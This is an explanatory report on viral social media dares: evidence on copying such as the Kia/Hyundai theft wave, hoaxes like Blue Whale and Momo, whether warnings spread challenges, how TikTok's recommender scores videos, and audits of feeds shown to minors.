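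*A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* (Laghmiche, Dupire and Franck, 2024) describes two girls in Brussels whose injuries would be easy to miss in any count. A nine-year-old came to hospital with a cold burn on her hand from a pain-endurance dare. A 15-year-old had an unexplained wound on her forearm, and her doctors ran blood tests, took a biopsy and eventually grafted skin onto it before she admitted that she had been copying a cupping challenge. Both girls had seen the dares on TikTok, which is clearer evidence of exposure than most of the blackout cases offer. The report doesn't record whether they had searched for the videos.

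Doctors and parents may also worry that taking part in challenges is a sign of suicidal intent. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* provides limited evidence on this. Dutch researchers interviewed parents and friends of 35 of the 81 young people aged 10 to 20 who died by suicide in the Netherlands in 2017. Five of the 35 had taken part in challenges, and three of these challenges involved physical harm. None of the people interviewed attributed the death to a challenge, although some thought challenges could encourage impulsive behaviour in vulnerable teenagers.

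Five out of 35 is 14%, lower than the 21% of teenagers in TikTok's survey who had done any kind of challenge. The comparison is rough, because parents and friends won't know everything a teenager did. But the study had no control group, so it gives no reason to think challenges were more common among those who died.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The best measurements of copying come from a wave of car thefts, because police and insurers record stolen cars whether or not anyone admits to a dare. Many Kia and Hyundai cars from model years 2011 to 2021 lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars in 2021, and in June 2022 the videos suddenly became popular across the United States.

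*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) uses monthly police figures from 60 large cities to compare thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes, before and after June 2022. A general rise in theft caused by the pandemic or a shortage of police should have affected other makes too. The two groups moved in parallel until June 2022, but over the next 15 months thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose by 656% relative to other makes, equivalent to a typical city going from about 10 a month to about 75. Rollins estimates that there were about 64,000 extra thefts in total.

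He then compared cities by how many Facebook friends their residents had around Milwaukee. People in the more connected cities searched more for the videos, and the rise in Kia and Hyundai thefts was about 54% larger there than in less connected cities. In a separate sample of 825 police departments, he found no matching rise in violent or drug crime, so a general crime wave is an unlikely explanation.

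Some of the thieves were adults. Fortune (2023) reported that police in a dozen cities blamed the trend for some of the increase in juvenile arrests, while criminologists urged caution about how large a part teenagers played. Rollins's arrest figures support both points. Compared with the less connected cities, arrests for vehicle theft in the better-connected ones rose by 27% among under-18s, though that estimate is noisy, and by 33% among 18- to 25-year-olds. They rose by 13% among people aged 26 to 30 and showed no clear change above that age.

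This is good evidence that many people copied the thefts after the videos became popular, but weaker evidence about the role of recommender systems. Rollins suggests that platforms' algorithms promoted the videos, but he had no data on what they recommended, and people passing clips to one another would explain the link with Facebook friendships at least as well. News coverage may have helped too. He also had to leave out Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver because thefts there had risen before June 2022, so the method could evidently spread locally without a nationwide craze.

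Insurance theft claims for Hyundai and Kia vehicles were close to the national average before 2020, began to climb in mid-2020 and peaked in mid-2023, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025). IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that by the second half of 2023 these claims were more than 11 times as frequent as in early 2020, and more than eight times as frequent as for other brands. Videos that became popular in 2022 can't explain the early part of the climb, and the institute attributes the increase only "partly" to videos.

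In February 2023 the manufacturers began offering a free software upgrade that makes the cars harder to steal. The institute found 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars than for eligible cars without the upgrade, after adjusting for location, driver age and other factors. Vandalism claims were 50% higher for upgraded cars, possibly because thieves damaged them before finding that they wouldn't start. Owners who get the upgrade may also be more careful about where they park, which could explain part of the difference in theft claims. By late 2024 claims were also falling for cars without the upgrade, perhaps because thieves had lost interest.

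The thefts show that a viral dare can change what thousands of people do, but we can't use the size of this effect to estimate how many people would copy a different dare, such as the blackout challenge. The car videos taught people how to steal something they might have wanted anyway, and much of the harm fell on others. Choking-game videos offer no such reward, and the danger is to the viewer who copies them.

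### Why nobody has a reliable total

Even for the car thefts, the number of deaths is uncertain. In February 2023, *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft of Millions of Vehicles*, by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, linked the challenge to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. By then, news media had reported 42 crashes and 21 deaths, according to *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*, by the vehicle-safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. It adds that no single body seemed to be keeping an official count. The consultancy's own tally starts in June 2021, a year before the videos became popular nationally, so some of those deaths may have had nothing to do with the videos.

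Unlike crashes involving stolen cars, most challenge injuries are not public events with police reports. Hospitals and death registers classify an injury by its physical cause, such as a fall, a burn or a poisoning, and the standard codes have no category for online challenges. A child who breaks both wrists in the Superman challenge is therefore recorded like any other child who fell. Researchers could read doctors' notes instead, but these include a challenge only if someone asked about it and the patient answered honestly.

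Deaths from the choking game are even harder to count, because officials may record them as suicides, and some of the strangulations they record as accidents had nothing to do with the game.

Press counts don't rely on the codes, but a journalist who finds 20 deaths doesn't know how many children tried the act and survived, or how many watched the video and did nothing. Surveys can provide some of this information, but they can't include anyone who has died, and they are usually too small to pick up rare acts.

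### How rare copying adds up to deaths

The expected number of deaths from a video is the number of people who see it, times the share of viewers who try the challenge, times the share of attempts that are fatal. If, to use invented numbers, one viewer in 10,000 tries the challenge and one attempt in 500 is fatal, the expected toll is one death per 5 million viewers.

| People who see the video | Expected attempts | Expected deaths |
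|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.2 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 2 |
| 30 million | 3,000 | 6 |

Even if only one in 10,000 viewers tries the act and only one in 500 of those who try it dies, we should expect two deaths among 10 million viewers. Ten million is a plausible audience for a popular clip, although public view counts overstate audience size because people watch videos more than once.

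A random survey of 5,400 of those 10 million viewers would probably find nobody who had tried the dare, since the expected number is only about 0.5. Yearly deaths would also be hard to interpret. With two expected, chance alone would produce none about one year in seven, and five or more about one year in 19. The count could therefore fall to zero while the video was still dangerous, or rise to five without the video becoming more dangerous.

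Some of these deaths would have happened without the video. If half of the 1,000 would have tried the dare anyway, the video caused one of the two deaths.

The attempt rate also depends on who watches. An audience of 30 million will include many adults who would never try the act, which lowers the rate. But if a recommender system shows the video mainly to teenagers who like watching stunts, the rate could be much higher than one in 10,000, and a smaller audience could produce as many deaths.

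## Do hoaxes, warnings and news reports spread challenges?

Those estimates assume that a video of the dare exists and that some viewers copy it. There is little evidence of either for a few of the most famous challenges. Sceptics argue that these challenges began as rumours and that newspapers, police forces and schools repeated one another's warnings, which spread the idea to far more children than any video had. If the sceptics are right, a news report about a challenge is weak evidence that anyone is doing it, and warning children about it may do harm.

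### Blue Whale and Momo

*Blue Whale* (Adeane, 2019) traces the supposed suicide game to a May 2016 article by Galina Mursalieva in the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta. Mursalieva wrote that "curators" in groups on the social network VKontakte were setting teenagers the game's 50 tasks. She estimated that 130 children might have died because of these groups between November 2015 and April 2016.

Evgeny Berg, a journalist at the Russian outlet Meduza, told Adeane that the figure of 130 came from Sergey Pestov, whose daughter had killed herself around Christmas 2015. Pestov had searched press reports and other public sources and counted the suicides he thought were connected with the groups. Mursalieva rejects this and says she relied on the conclusions of more than 200 bereaved parents. On either account, the number covers suicides that parents associated with the groups. The groups may not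 have caused them, since teenagers who are already suicidal may well join groups where people discuss suicide. By January 2019 neither police nor journalists had proved a link for a single death.

The best evidence about the groups comes from Russian folklorists. For *Death Groups*, Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues spent nine months observing more than 50 groups, where teenagers were waiting for the game to start. All the curators they met were schoolchildren aged 12 to 14. Arkhipova told Adeane that these children were acting out a game they knew from the press.

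This doesn't rule out that an adult had tried something similar in private chats before the article appeared. Prosecutors charged Philipp Budeikin, a 21-year-old who said he had created the game, with inciting teenagers to suicide. He pleaded guilty in May 2017 and received a three-year sentence. But 14 of the 15 original charges had collapsed within about a month of his arrest, and friends told Berg that he had posted shocking material to win followers for his music. His conviction is a good reason not to call the groups harmless, but it isn't evidence for the 50 tasks or the 130 deaths.

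According to Arkhipova and colleagues, the panic in Russia peaked in February and March 2017, with heavy press coverage, medical inspections at schools and warnings to parents about mass suicides. One message in a parents' WhatsApp group cited a police letter and predicted 5,000 suicides that Sunday. Someone who had passed on a warning attributed to the Interior Ministry later admitted to a journalist that no such letter had come and said, "we didn't check this information".

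In *Online Suicide Games*, Bada and Clayton (2020) found that Cambridgeshire Police in Britain had also warned parents of "a sinister social media suicide game" and that an officer in Devon and Cornwall had posted a similar warning. Both said they had no reports of anyone in their area taking part.

Momo was a similar story about an anonymous contact, pictured as a grotesque doll, who sent children threats and increasingly dangerous instructions. According to TheJournal.ie (2019), the story spread in February 2019 as schools and police departments posted warnings, news media around the world reported them, and Kim Kardashian then appealed to YouTube for help. YouTube replied that it had seen "no recent evidence" of videos promoting the challenge. One children's organisation had more enquiries about Momo from the press than from parents, according to The Conversation.

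YouTube's statement needs careful reading, because people had certainly made videos about Momo, including some in which they messaged supposed Momo accounts. But nobody has found good evidence of a game that led children to kill themselves.

Bada and Clayton conclude that warnings and media reports mainly serve to spread "the challenge culture". They show that authorities warned about games without having any cases, but they offer much less evidence about how children reacted. They interviewed only five people. They also counted how often people shared or mentioned news articles online, and found about 718,500 references to BBC coverage of Momo, compared with 7,700 to its coverage of Blue Whale. The count doesn't separate articles that spread the scare from articles that debunked it. In one school, children were interested before the school issued its warning, which it emailed to parents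 after teachers overheard children planning to call Momo at the weekend.

### What people posted about Blue Whale

A warning can be risky even if the challenge is a hoax, because it may describe self-harm in ways that vulnerable teenagers imitate. *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge* looked at this risk in 60 YouTube videos, 1,112 comments on them and 150 Twitter posts. The videos were the first relevant results of a YouTube search for the challenge's name. Two researchers independently sorted all the material by theme, then settled their disagreements.

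The researchers classed 50 of the 60 videos and 103 of the 150 tweets as attempts to raise awareness or discourage people from taking part.

They then checked the videos, but not the comments or tweets, against nine guidelines from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, a US organisation. Four of the guidelines cover helpful content to include, such as where to find support, and the other five cover things to avoid, such as glorifying suicide or describing methods in detail. Only one video followed all nine, and the average video broke nearly six. Based on how many guidelines each video broke, the researchers rated 22 videos (37%) more unsafe than safe, 30 neutral and eight more safe than unsafe. Forty-seven videos didn't include where to get help, and 45 gave too much detail about victims or methods.

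The 20 most-viewed videos had 97% of the 47 million views. Ten of them were more unsafe than safe, compared with six of the middle 20 and six of the least-viewed 20. (The paper misprints the last two counts. The figures here come from its percentages, and all three add up to its total of 22.) With so few videos, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study didn't measure how the videos affected viewers. The 45 videos with excessive detail are more worrying than the overall scores, because a video that leaves out treatments for depression breaks a guideline without giving anyone a new idea. There is also some sign that warnings attracted would-be players. About 16% of the comments came from people who described someone's experience or asked to take part, including one who wanted a link to the game. *White or Blue, the Whale gets its Vengeance* (2018), which treats the game as real,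 also describes people posting publicly in the hope that a curator would notice them, and an account that pretended to be a curator. Some of these people were surely joking or looking for attention, and neither study shows how many were serious.

### Do warnings create the interest they are meant to prevent?

A warning can't have caused earlier interest in a challenge. If interest was low before the warning and rose straight after it, with no other obvious explanation, the warning or the coverage of it probably caused the rise.

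The poison centres' first alert could not have caused the first surge of the Tide Pod challenge, because the 39 deliberate teenage cases it reported had all happened before it came out. News reports are harder to rule out as a cause. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says safety watchdogs issued their warnings in reply to journalists' questions, after a wave of news coverage had already begun.

*Only 86 teens ate Tide Pods* (Tait, 2018) shows how news coverage of the Tide Pod challenge escalated. USA Today wrote that teenagers were putting the laundry capsules in their mouths. The next day The Independent wrote that teenagers were "risking death", and the website Unilad then reported that the challenge had poisoned hundreds. Tait thinks that most participants only pretended to eat the capsules and that news stories kept reusing pictures of the few who bit into them.

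The daily rate of cases more than doubled in the week after the alert. Vogt reports that the chief executive of the poison centres' association said the trend had grown "despite repeated warnings". A sceptic would say the warnings were partly responsible. The dates fit both views, but they also fit a craze that was still growing for other reasons. Tide's maker also posted warnings that week, and YouTube began removing the videos on 18 January, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one measure.

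*Impact of social media “challenges” on poison center case volume* (2024) compared Google searches with poison-centre records for four substances, including laundry capsules and cinnamon. For each substance, cases among school-aged children rose around the time when searches for the challenge peaked, so the peaks are unlikely to reflect only adults' talk about something no child was doing. But people search after seeing a video, a news report or an official warning, so the study can't show which of these came first, and it doesn't claim to show cause.

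The order of events is much clearer for "NyQuil chicken", a joke about cooking chicken in a cold medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against it in September 2022 and called it a "recent" challenge. Gizmodo and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction looked at Google searches, and Casiano (2022) obtained search figures from TikTok.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The joke appears on the message board 4chan and on YouTube |
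| January 2022 | It appears on TikTok, and Google searches reach their highest level |
| 14 September 2022 | Fewer than five TikTok searches |
| 15 September | The FDA publishes its warning |
| 18 September | Google searches begin to rise again |
| 20 September | Google searches spike, as news media report the warning |
| 21 September | About 7,000 TikTok searches |

The FDA's warning almost certainly caused the September wave of interest, mostly through the news stories about it. TikTok had a reason to release figures that made the FDA look responsible, but the Google data show the same order of events. The January peak was higher and came without an FDA warning, so the joke could also spread without one.

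The FDA's warning increased attention to NyQuil chicken, but there is no sign that it increased poisonings. Snopes' *The ‘NyQuil Chicken Challenge’ Prompted an FDA Warning* (2022) found no evidence that more than a few people had ever cooked and eaten the dish, and Ryan Marino, a toxicologist, told Gizmodo that he hadn't heard of any patients. Techdirt's *FDA Streisands NyQuil Chicken Into Being A Thing* (2022) takes the episode as proof that officials turned a joke into a trend. They did turn it into news, but 7,000 searches were few for an app with well over 100 million American users, and many of the people searching were presumably curious about the story.

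Warnings are sometimes meant to prompt searches. When English health officials issued an alert about strep A infections in December 2022, Google searches for the illness rose from 3% to 63% of their maximum on the same day, according to *Dynamics of public health messaging and healthcare activity in children*. Earlier news of deaths had barely increased searches. Looking up symptoms is useful for parents, but the same response to a warning about a dare may not be useful for a 12-year-old.

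Experts who spoke to Gizmodo disagreed about the risk. Yotam Ophir, who studies health communication, thought national attention could lead young people to join in. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health misinformation, said research suggests that fears of debunking backfiring are "likely overstated". Both could be right, because the research Caulfield had in mind is about whether repeating a false claim makes people believe it, and a teenager can know that a dare is dangerous and still want to try it.

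### A paid campaign to blame TikTok

A paid campaign was behind some of the press coverage. In March 2022 the Washington Post revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was paying the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022) reprints that report, which draws on the firm's internal emails.

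The firm's staff kept a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips", with links to local news stories that blamed TikTok for dangerous trends. The firm encouraged its local operatives to publicise such trends in their own markets, and one employee's "dream" was a headline calling TikTok the most harmful social media space for children. The firm pushed stories about "devious licks", a vandalism challenge in schools, in four states and Washington, D.C. In October 2021 it spread a Hawaiian news report about a "slap a teacher" challenge that didn't exist on TikTok. The rumours about both challenges had started on Facebook.

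Meta's spokesman defended the campaign, saying all platforms should face scrutiny in line with their success. Targeted Victory's chief executive disputed parts of the report after it appeared, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pays GOP Consultancy To Undermine TikTok In Public Arena*.

The campaign is a reason to be careful about counting news stories, because ten local reports of the same trend may all come from one rumour and one firm's press work. The behaviour may still be real. Platformer's *The lesson Facebook won't learn* describes "devious licks" as rooted in fact, even though it also began as a rumour on Facebook. The activities in the emails date from late 2021 and early 2022, well after the penny incidents in Massachusetts and the death in Palermo, so they can't explain how those stories arose.

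### What exaggeration can't explain away

The sceptics are right about Blue Whale and Momo as the press described them, and mostly right about the chicken, but their argument doesn't hold for every challenge. In Massachusetts, the scorched socket and the school fire prompted the fire marshal's warning. Mason Bogard filmed himself attempting the choking game, which had been killing children for years before anyone called it a TikTok challenge. Tait, who calls the Tide Pod coverage a moral panic, accepts that teenagers were swallowing detergent.

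Scepticism is more useful against particular claims about these challenges. We should be less confident that a death was part of a trend when we are relying on a newspaper's word, as Archie Battersbee's inquest illustrates. We also have reason to doubt that a burst of news stories reflects a burst of attempts.

A hoax can also become partly real. The schoolchildren who acted as curators started private chats and proposed the game to others, even if they had got the idea from the press.

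### Warning without advertising the dare

Child-safety bodies mostly advise adults to talk to children about the risk without introducing them to the challenge. Thinkuknow, a British online-safety service, tells parents not to name or explain a viral scare to a child who hasn't heard of it, because the child may get curious and look for it. It suggests instead reminding children that they can always tell their parents about something worrying online, and showing them how to report it and close the app.

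If adults know that a young person is already aware of the game, New Zealand's Mental Health Foundation advises them in its *MHF statement on the Momo Challenge* to ask directly whether the young person or anyone they know is taking part. It strongly discourages sharing details or images of Momo, which were themselves distressing young people.

Bada and Clayton recommend that officials check whether a warning relates to real events before publishing it. A 2020 handbook by misinformation researchers, cited by Gizmodo, suggests quietly monitoring a false story while few people know it and debunking it often once it has spread. The FDA did nearly the reverse with NyQuil chicken, warning about it eight months after it peaked.

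Saying nothing can also do harm when the danger is real. Nearly all the parents in CDC's detailed choking-game cases had never heard of the game before their child died, and a warning might have helped them recognise it. Such a warning can go to parents and doctors and describe the signs to look for without explaining how the act works. Leaving out the method matters because a warning can lose its context, as when Alexa took the penny challenge from an article that warned against it. Some precautions don't require mentioning a dare to children. The FDA's update, for example, also told parents how to store medicines safely, which protects children whether or not anyone is really cooking chicken in them.

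## How does a recommender system come to spread a dare?

Unlike a newspaper or a police force, a recommender system can spread a dare without anyone deciding to publicise it. It ranks a clip of a dare by the same calculation as a cooking video, and the dare sometimes scores higher.

### From upload to screen

TikTok describes the steps in a guide that predates the 2026 change in its US ownership. Software and human moderators first check each upload. They remove videos that break the rules and keep some others off the For You page. If this check misses a dangerous dare, the later steps treat it like any other video.

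The system then uses a quick, rough step to cut the pool to a few hundred candidates, because scoring every video for every user would take far too long, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Next, machine-learning models predict what the user would do with each candidate. TikTok predicts, among other things, whether the user will like, share, comment on, skip or finish the video, and whether they will watch it for a certain time. Narayanan summarizes the method as asking how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have responded to the same posts, and there is plenty of data on that. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. A newly posted clip has no record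 yet, so the models have to rely more on information such as its caption and hashtags.

The system combines the predictions into one score per video and sorts the candidates by score. It then replaces some of the top videos if they are too alike, for instance because they use the same sound. TikTok also applies other rules, including one that excludes videos by users under 16 from recommendation. Finally, the app plays the selected video and records what the user does, and the system uses those records to make its next predictions.

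### What the score rewards

In 2021 the New York Times obtained an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", written by the company's engineering team in Beijing, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. Gizmodo reprinted the scoring formula from the Times report:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

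The Times didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* suggests that P and E are the models' predictions for one user and one video, and V is the value the company places on each action. On this reading, P(like) is the chance that the user likes the video, and E(playtime) is how long the user will probably watch. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, the equation is "highly simplified", and the real one is much more complicated but follows the same logic.

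Suppose the company values a like at 5 points, a comment at 10, each second of watching at 0.2 and a play at 1 (these numbers are invented). The system is ranking two 15-second clips for a 13-year-old. In one, a boy does something dangerous, and viewers don't find out until the end whether he is all right. In the other, a girl teaches a juggling trick.

| Action | Value | Stunt: prediction | Stunt: points | Juggling: prediction | Juggling: points |
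|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Comment | 10 | 4% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Seconds watched | 0.2 | 14 | 2.80 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Play | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 4.45 | | 3.10 |

The formula has no term for danger, and it scores the stunt higher even though this viewer is less likely to like it. Most of the stunt's lead comes from watch time and some from comments, many of which may be people telling the boy to stop.

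The result depends on the weights, which the company chooses. If only likes counted, the juggling clip would come first. The company could also subtract points for risk. If a classifier gave the stunt a 50% chance of breaking the safety rules and the penalty for a violation was 3 points, the stunt's score would drop to 2.95, below the juggling clip's. Narayanan reports that platforms increasingly include such scores, such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech, and may show a post to fewer people because of them.

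In August 2026 Pennsylvania's attorney general sued TikTok under the state's consumer protection law. The complaint quotes an internal document as saying that the algorithm "doesn't care about the content". The state chose this line to support its case, but TikTok presents the same property as a virtue. Its guide lists "content neutrality" among the system's aims, meaning that the feed should be impartial between communities and views. A ranking that is neutral about content doesn't take danger into account, so the moderation check has to catch whatever is unsafe.

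Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company's goal was not to maximise the time people spend on the app. He may be right, since the leaked document gives the "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users, but the formula still awards points for time spent watching.

### How a child gets a dare without asking

A new user who doesn't pick any interests starts with a general feed of popular videos, according to TikTok (2023). If a dare is popular that week and has passed moderation, that feed could include it. The Pennsylvania complaint alleges that a video starts playing as soon as the app opens, and that users can't turn this off in the For You page. A user would therefore see each clip unless they swiped past it.

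If a user watches a dare video to the end, perhaps just to see whether the boy in it gets hurt, the system records a completed view. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues) contrasts TikTok with services where people start by choosing whom to follow. TikTok infers new users' interests from signals such as how long they watch, which gives them less explicit control over what they see.

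A dare can also reach a user through people they have never met. TikTok's guide gives the example of two users who have responded to the same two videos. If one of them then responds to a third, the system may predict that the other will too. So it may show a dangerous dare to a boy who watches skateboarding falls because other people who watch such falls watched the dare video to the end.

Users can skip a video or mark it "Not interested", and the system predicts both responses. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes complaints that unwanted videos keep coming even after people skip them or press the button. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a child frightened by a dare may not be able to get rid of it easily.

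The system can respond to her behaviour in two ways. The models use her recent actions to make predictions, so her feed can change while the models stay the same. The company can also retrain the models on what everyone did, which changes the predictions for other people like her.

Retraining can be very fast. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a retraining system of the same name from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The software logs each user action, such as a click or a like, and combines it with data about the user and the item to make a training example. One copy of the model trains on these examples as they arrive. At intervals of minutes, it sends updated numbers to the copy that serves users, but only for the users and items with recent activity. The software updates the slower-changing parts of the model once a day.

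In a live test on an advertising model, this continuous training improved ByteDance's measure of prediction accuracy by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, compared with training in occasional batches. The exact interval between updates seems to matter much less. On a public advertising dataset, updating every half hour instead of every five hours raised accuracy only from 79.66 to 79.80. Liu and colleagues report using Monolith in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product, but don't say whether the For You page uses Monolith. The paper is therefore good evidence that ByteDance could update a feed within minutes in 2022, but weaker evidence that TikTok's feed was updated that quickly.

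Even without fast retraining, a feed can narrow quickly. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that TikTok often amplifies videos matching a user's interests within about 200 recommendations, or a little over two days of viewing for the median user.

### Why dares score well

Many dares fit in a few seconds, and viewers often watch a short clip to the end. Narayanan points out that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company dropped its length limit, and thinks this may be because people finish them more often. Longer videos can also do well, since TikTok says finishing one is a strong sign of interest. A dare also has suspense, which gives people a reason to watch to the end and perhaps replay it.

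The high engagement with the Orbeez videos suggests that dares provoke reactions too. Narayanan describes a similar effect in advertising, where pictures of earwax and toenail fungus spread because a small fraction of people click on them and the software doesn't penalize them for disgusting everyone else.

Challenges differ from other shocking videos because viewers make their own versions. Interest in a clip of a car crash fades, but a successful dare leads to a stream of new clips with different people in them, which the system can recommend to people who have already seen the original. The copies usually share a hashtag or sound, so even a clip that nobody has watched yet resembles earlier ones that held people's attention. TikTok also mixes in some videos without many likes, partly to learn what is popular, which gives an unknown teenager's copy a chance of finding an audience.

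Two of TikTok's rules work against this. The similarity check can stop several copies from playing in a row, but it mostly spaces them out rather than blocking them. The rule about accounts under 16 should keep many children's copies out of other people's feeds, but it only works if the account lists the right age, and it doesn't stop a 13-year-old from watching a 17-year-old's attempt.

### When one video leads to more than one copy

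Whether a dare dies out or takes off depends on how many new videos each video leads to:

copies per video = average views per video × chance that a viewer posts a copy

If each video prompts fewer than one copy on average, each round of videos is smaller than the last, and if it prompts more than one, each round is larger. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people post a dare and one viewer in 10,000 posts a copy.

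| Average views per video | Copies per video | New videos in round 10 | Total videos after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | Fewer than 1 | 200 |
| 8,000 | 0.8 | 11 | 457 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 | 619 | 3,215 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 102,400 | 204,700 |

Raising views per video by 50%, from 8,000 to 12,000, multiplies the number of videos by seven. Total views rise even more, from about 3.7 million to 38.6 million. If every view came from a different person and one viewer in 5 million died, as in the earlier invented example, expected deaths would rise from less than one to nearly eight. The feed can cause this increase just by showing each video to more people, without making anyone more willing to copy the dare.

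By the same arithmetic, a modest cut in views can have a large effect. Reducing 12,000 views by a fifth gives 0.96 copies per video, and the total after ten rounds falls from about 3,200 to about 900. Narayanan saw an even sharper threshold in a simulation of a post spreading through a social network. Making people 10% less likely to see the post had little impact, but making them 20% less likely to see it reduced its reach tenfold. He stresses that his exact numbers don't matter, only that the effect can be sudden and hard to predict.

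The model leaves out a lot. Averages hide how unequal views are. On TikTok, an account's most popular video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one. Most copies of a dare may therefore reach almost nobody while one reaches millions, so a dare with an average above one can still die out by chance. No dare grows forever, because people get bored and those most willing to try it have already done so. The model also counts videos rather than attempts. In the Italian survey of hazardous games, far more pupils had played a game than had uploaded a recording, so each copy could represent many attempts.

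### TikTok's American feed since January 2026

Most public information about TikTok's recommender system describes it as it was before January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the app's US operations under a law that required ByteDance to sell them. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold another 30.1%, according to an internal memo described in Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025).

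The plan was to adapt the old recommender system rather than build a new one. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the venture would receive a licensed copy of the algorithm. The investment firm Silver Lake, one of the new owners, says the venture will retrain, test and update it on US users' data, inside Oracle's US cloud.

Who controls TikTok's algorithm is still in dispute. In December 2025, Reuters ran a story headlined *TikTok's Prized Algorithm to Remain Under ByteDance Control* (2025). The Justice Department (2026) took the opposite view in a July 2026 legal opinion on whether federal employees may use TikTok on government devices. It wrote that the venture functions independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. Investors in competing companies, who are challenging the deal in court, allege in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that the US unit and ByteDance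 kept a deep "operational relationship".

The Justice Department's account is the most recent of these, but it came from an administration that had arranged the deal and wanted to defend it. The Pennsylvania complaint says the algorithm "still belongs to" ByteDance, but it cites a 2022 letter and a 2020 news story, which can't show who controls the algorithm now.

For dangerous dares, it matters more whether the score has changed. Retraining on American data changes whose behaviour the models learn from, but the score can still reward watching time as before. The revisions that the Justice Department describes were meant to protect government information, and they may have left the ranking of a stunt and a juggling lesson unchanged.

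### Would people have watched anyway?

A defender of these feeds could say that they give people what they want. The predictions are based on what users did, so if everyone swiped past stunts, stunts would score badly and the feeds would stop recommending them. The millions of views of choking-game clips on YouTube suggest that people also looked for such videos long before TikTok. A feed also can't make people respond to whatever it shows them. According to Narayanan, users engage with a little over 5% of recommended posts on TikTok and under 1% on most other platforms.

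Demand is clearly part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the same users with the same tastes get different feeds when a company changes the weights. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare the same weight as 30 likes. It realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 its engineers cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5.

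People can also want posts that they judge to be bad. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to show fewer of the bad ones. The first version reduced them, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to blame either the users or the algorithm, since each keeps adjusting to the other.

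To separate demand from amplification, researchers need to compare feeds. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) used software to steer a TikTok account by choosing how to respond to each video. The account was shown twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. This shows that the feed responds to behaviour, which both sides accept, but not how much of this content the same behaviour would have brought up on a service that ranked videos differently.

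A platform could find out how dangerous dares reach its users by randomly assigning those users to different feeds. Some would keep the current ranking, some would get a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and others would get the usual candidate videos, ranked without counting watch time. If the chronological group saw as many dares as the group with the current ranking, friends and followed accounts were probably delivering them already. If the dares mostly disappeared for the group whose ranking ignored watch time, the weight on watch time would be responsible for much of the exposure.

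Even this test would miss part of the effect if the platform assigned people individually, because classmates with different feeds could still pass dares to each other. Narayanan points out that such experiments assume one user's behaviour doesn't affect another's, and copying breaks that assumption. A better test would assign whole cities or regions, then compare how many copies people posted as well as how many they saw. Platforms routinely run experiments on their feeds but rarely publish them. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms.

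## Do audits show that feeds push dangerous content to minors?

Outside researchers can't change how a platform ranks videos, so they test its feed with accounts they control. These tests, called audits, show that feeds play harmful videos to accounts registered as 13-year-olds, sometimes within minutes. They provide much less evidence about dangerous challenges, because most report a single figure that combines challenges with sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders and hate speech.

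### How an audit works

To audit a feed, researchers open new accounts, each with a stated age such as 13 or 18. A script, or a person following fixed instructions, then scrolls every feed the same way, for instance watching each video for 20 seconds and never pressing like. The researchers record what the app plays, and people or an AI model label each video as harmful or harmless. If the accounts differ only in stated age, that is probably the cause of any consistent difference between their feeds.

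Chance also affects audit results, because accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two identical accounts side by side and found that the hashtags in their feeds were only about 10% similar on average. A difference between the feeds of one 13-year-old's account and one adult's account may therefore have nothing to do with age.

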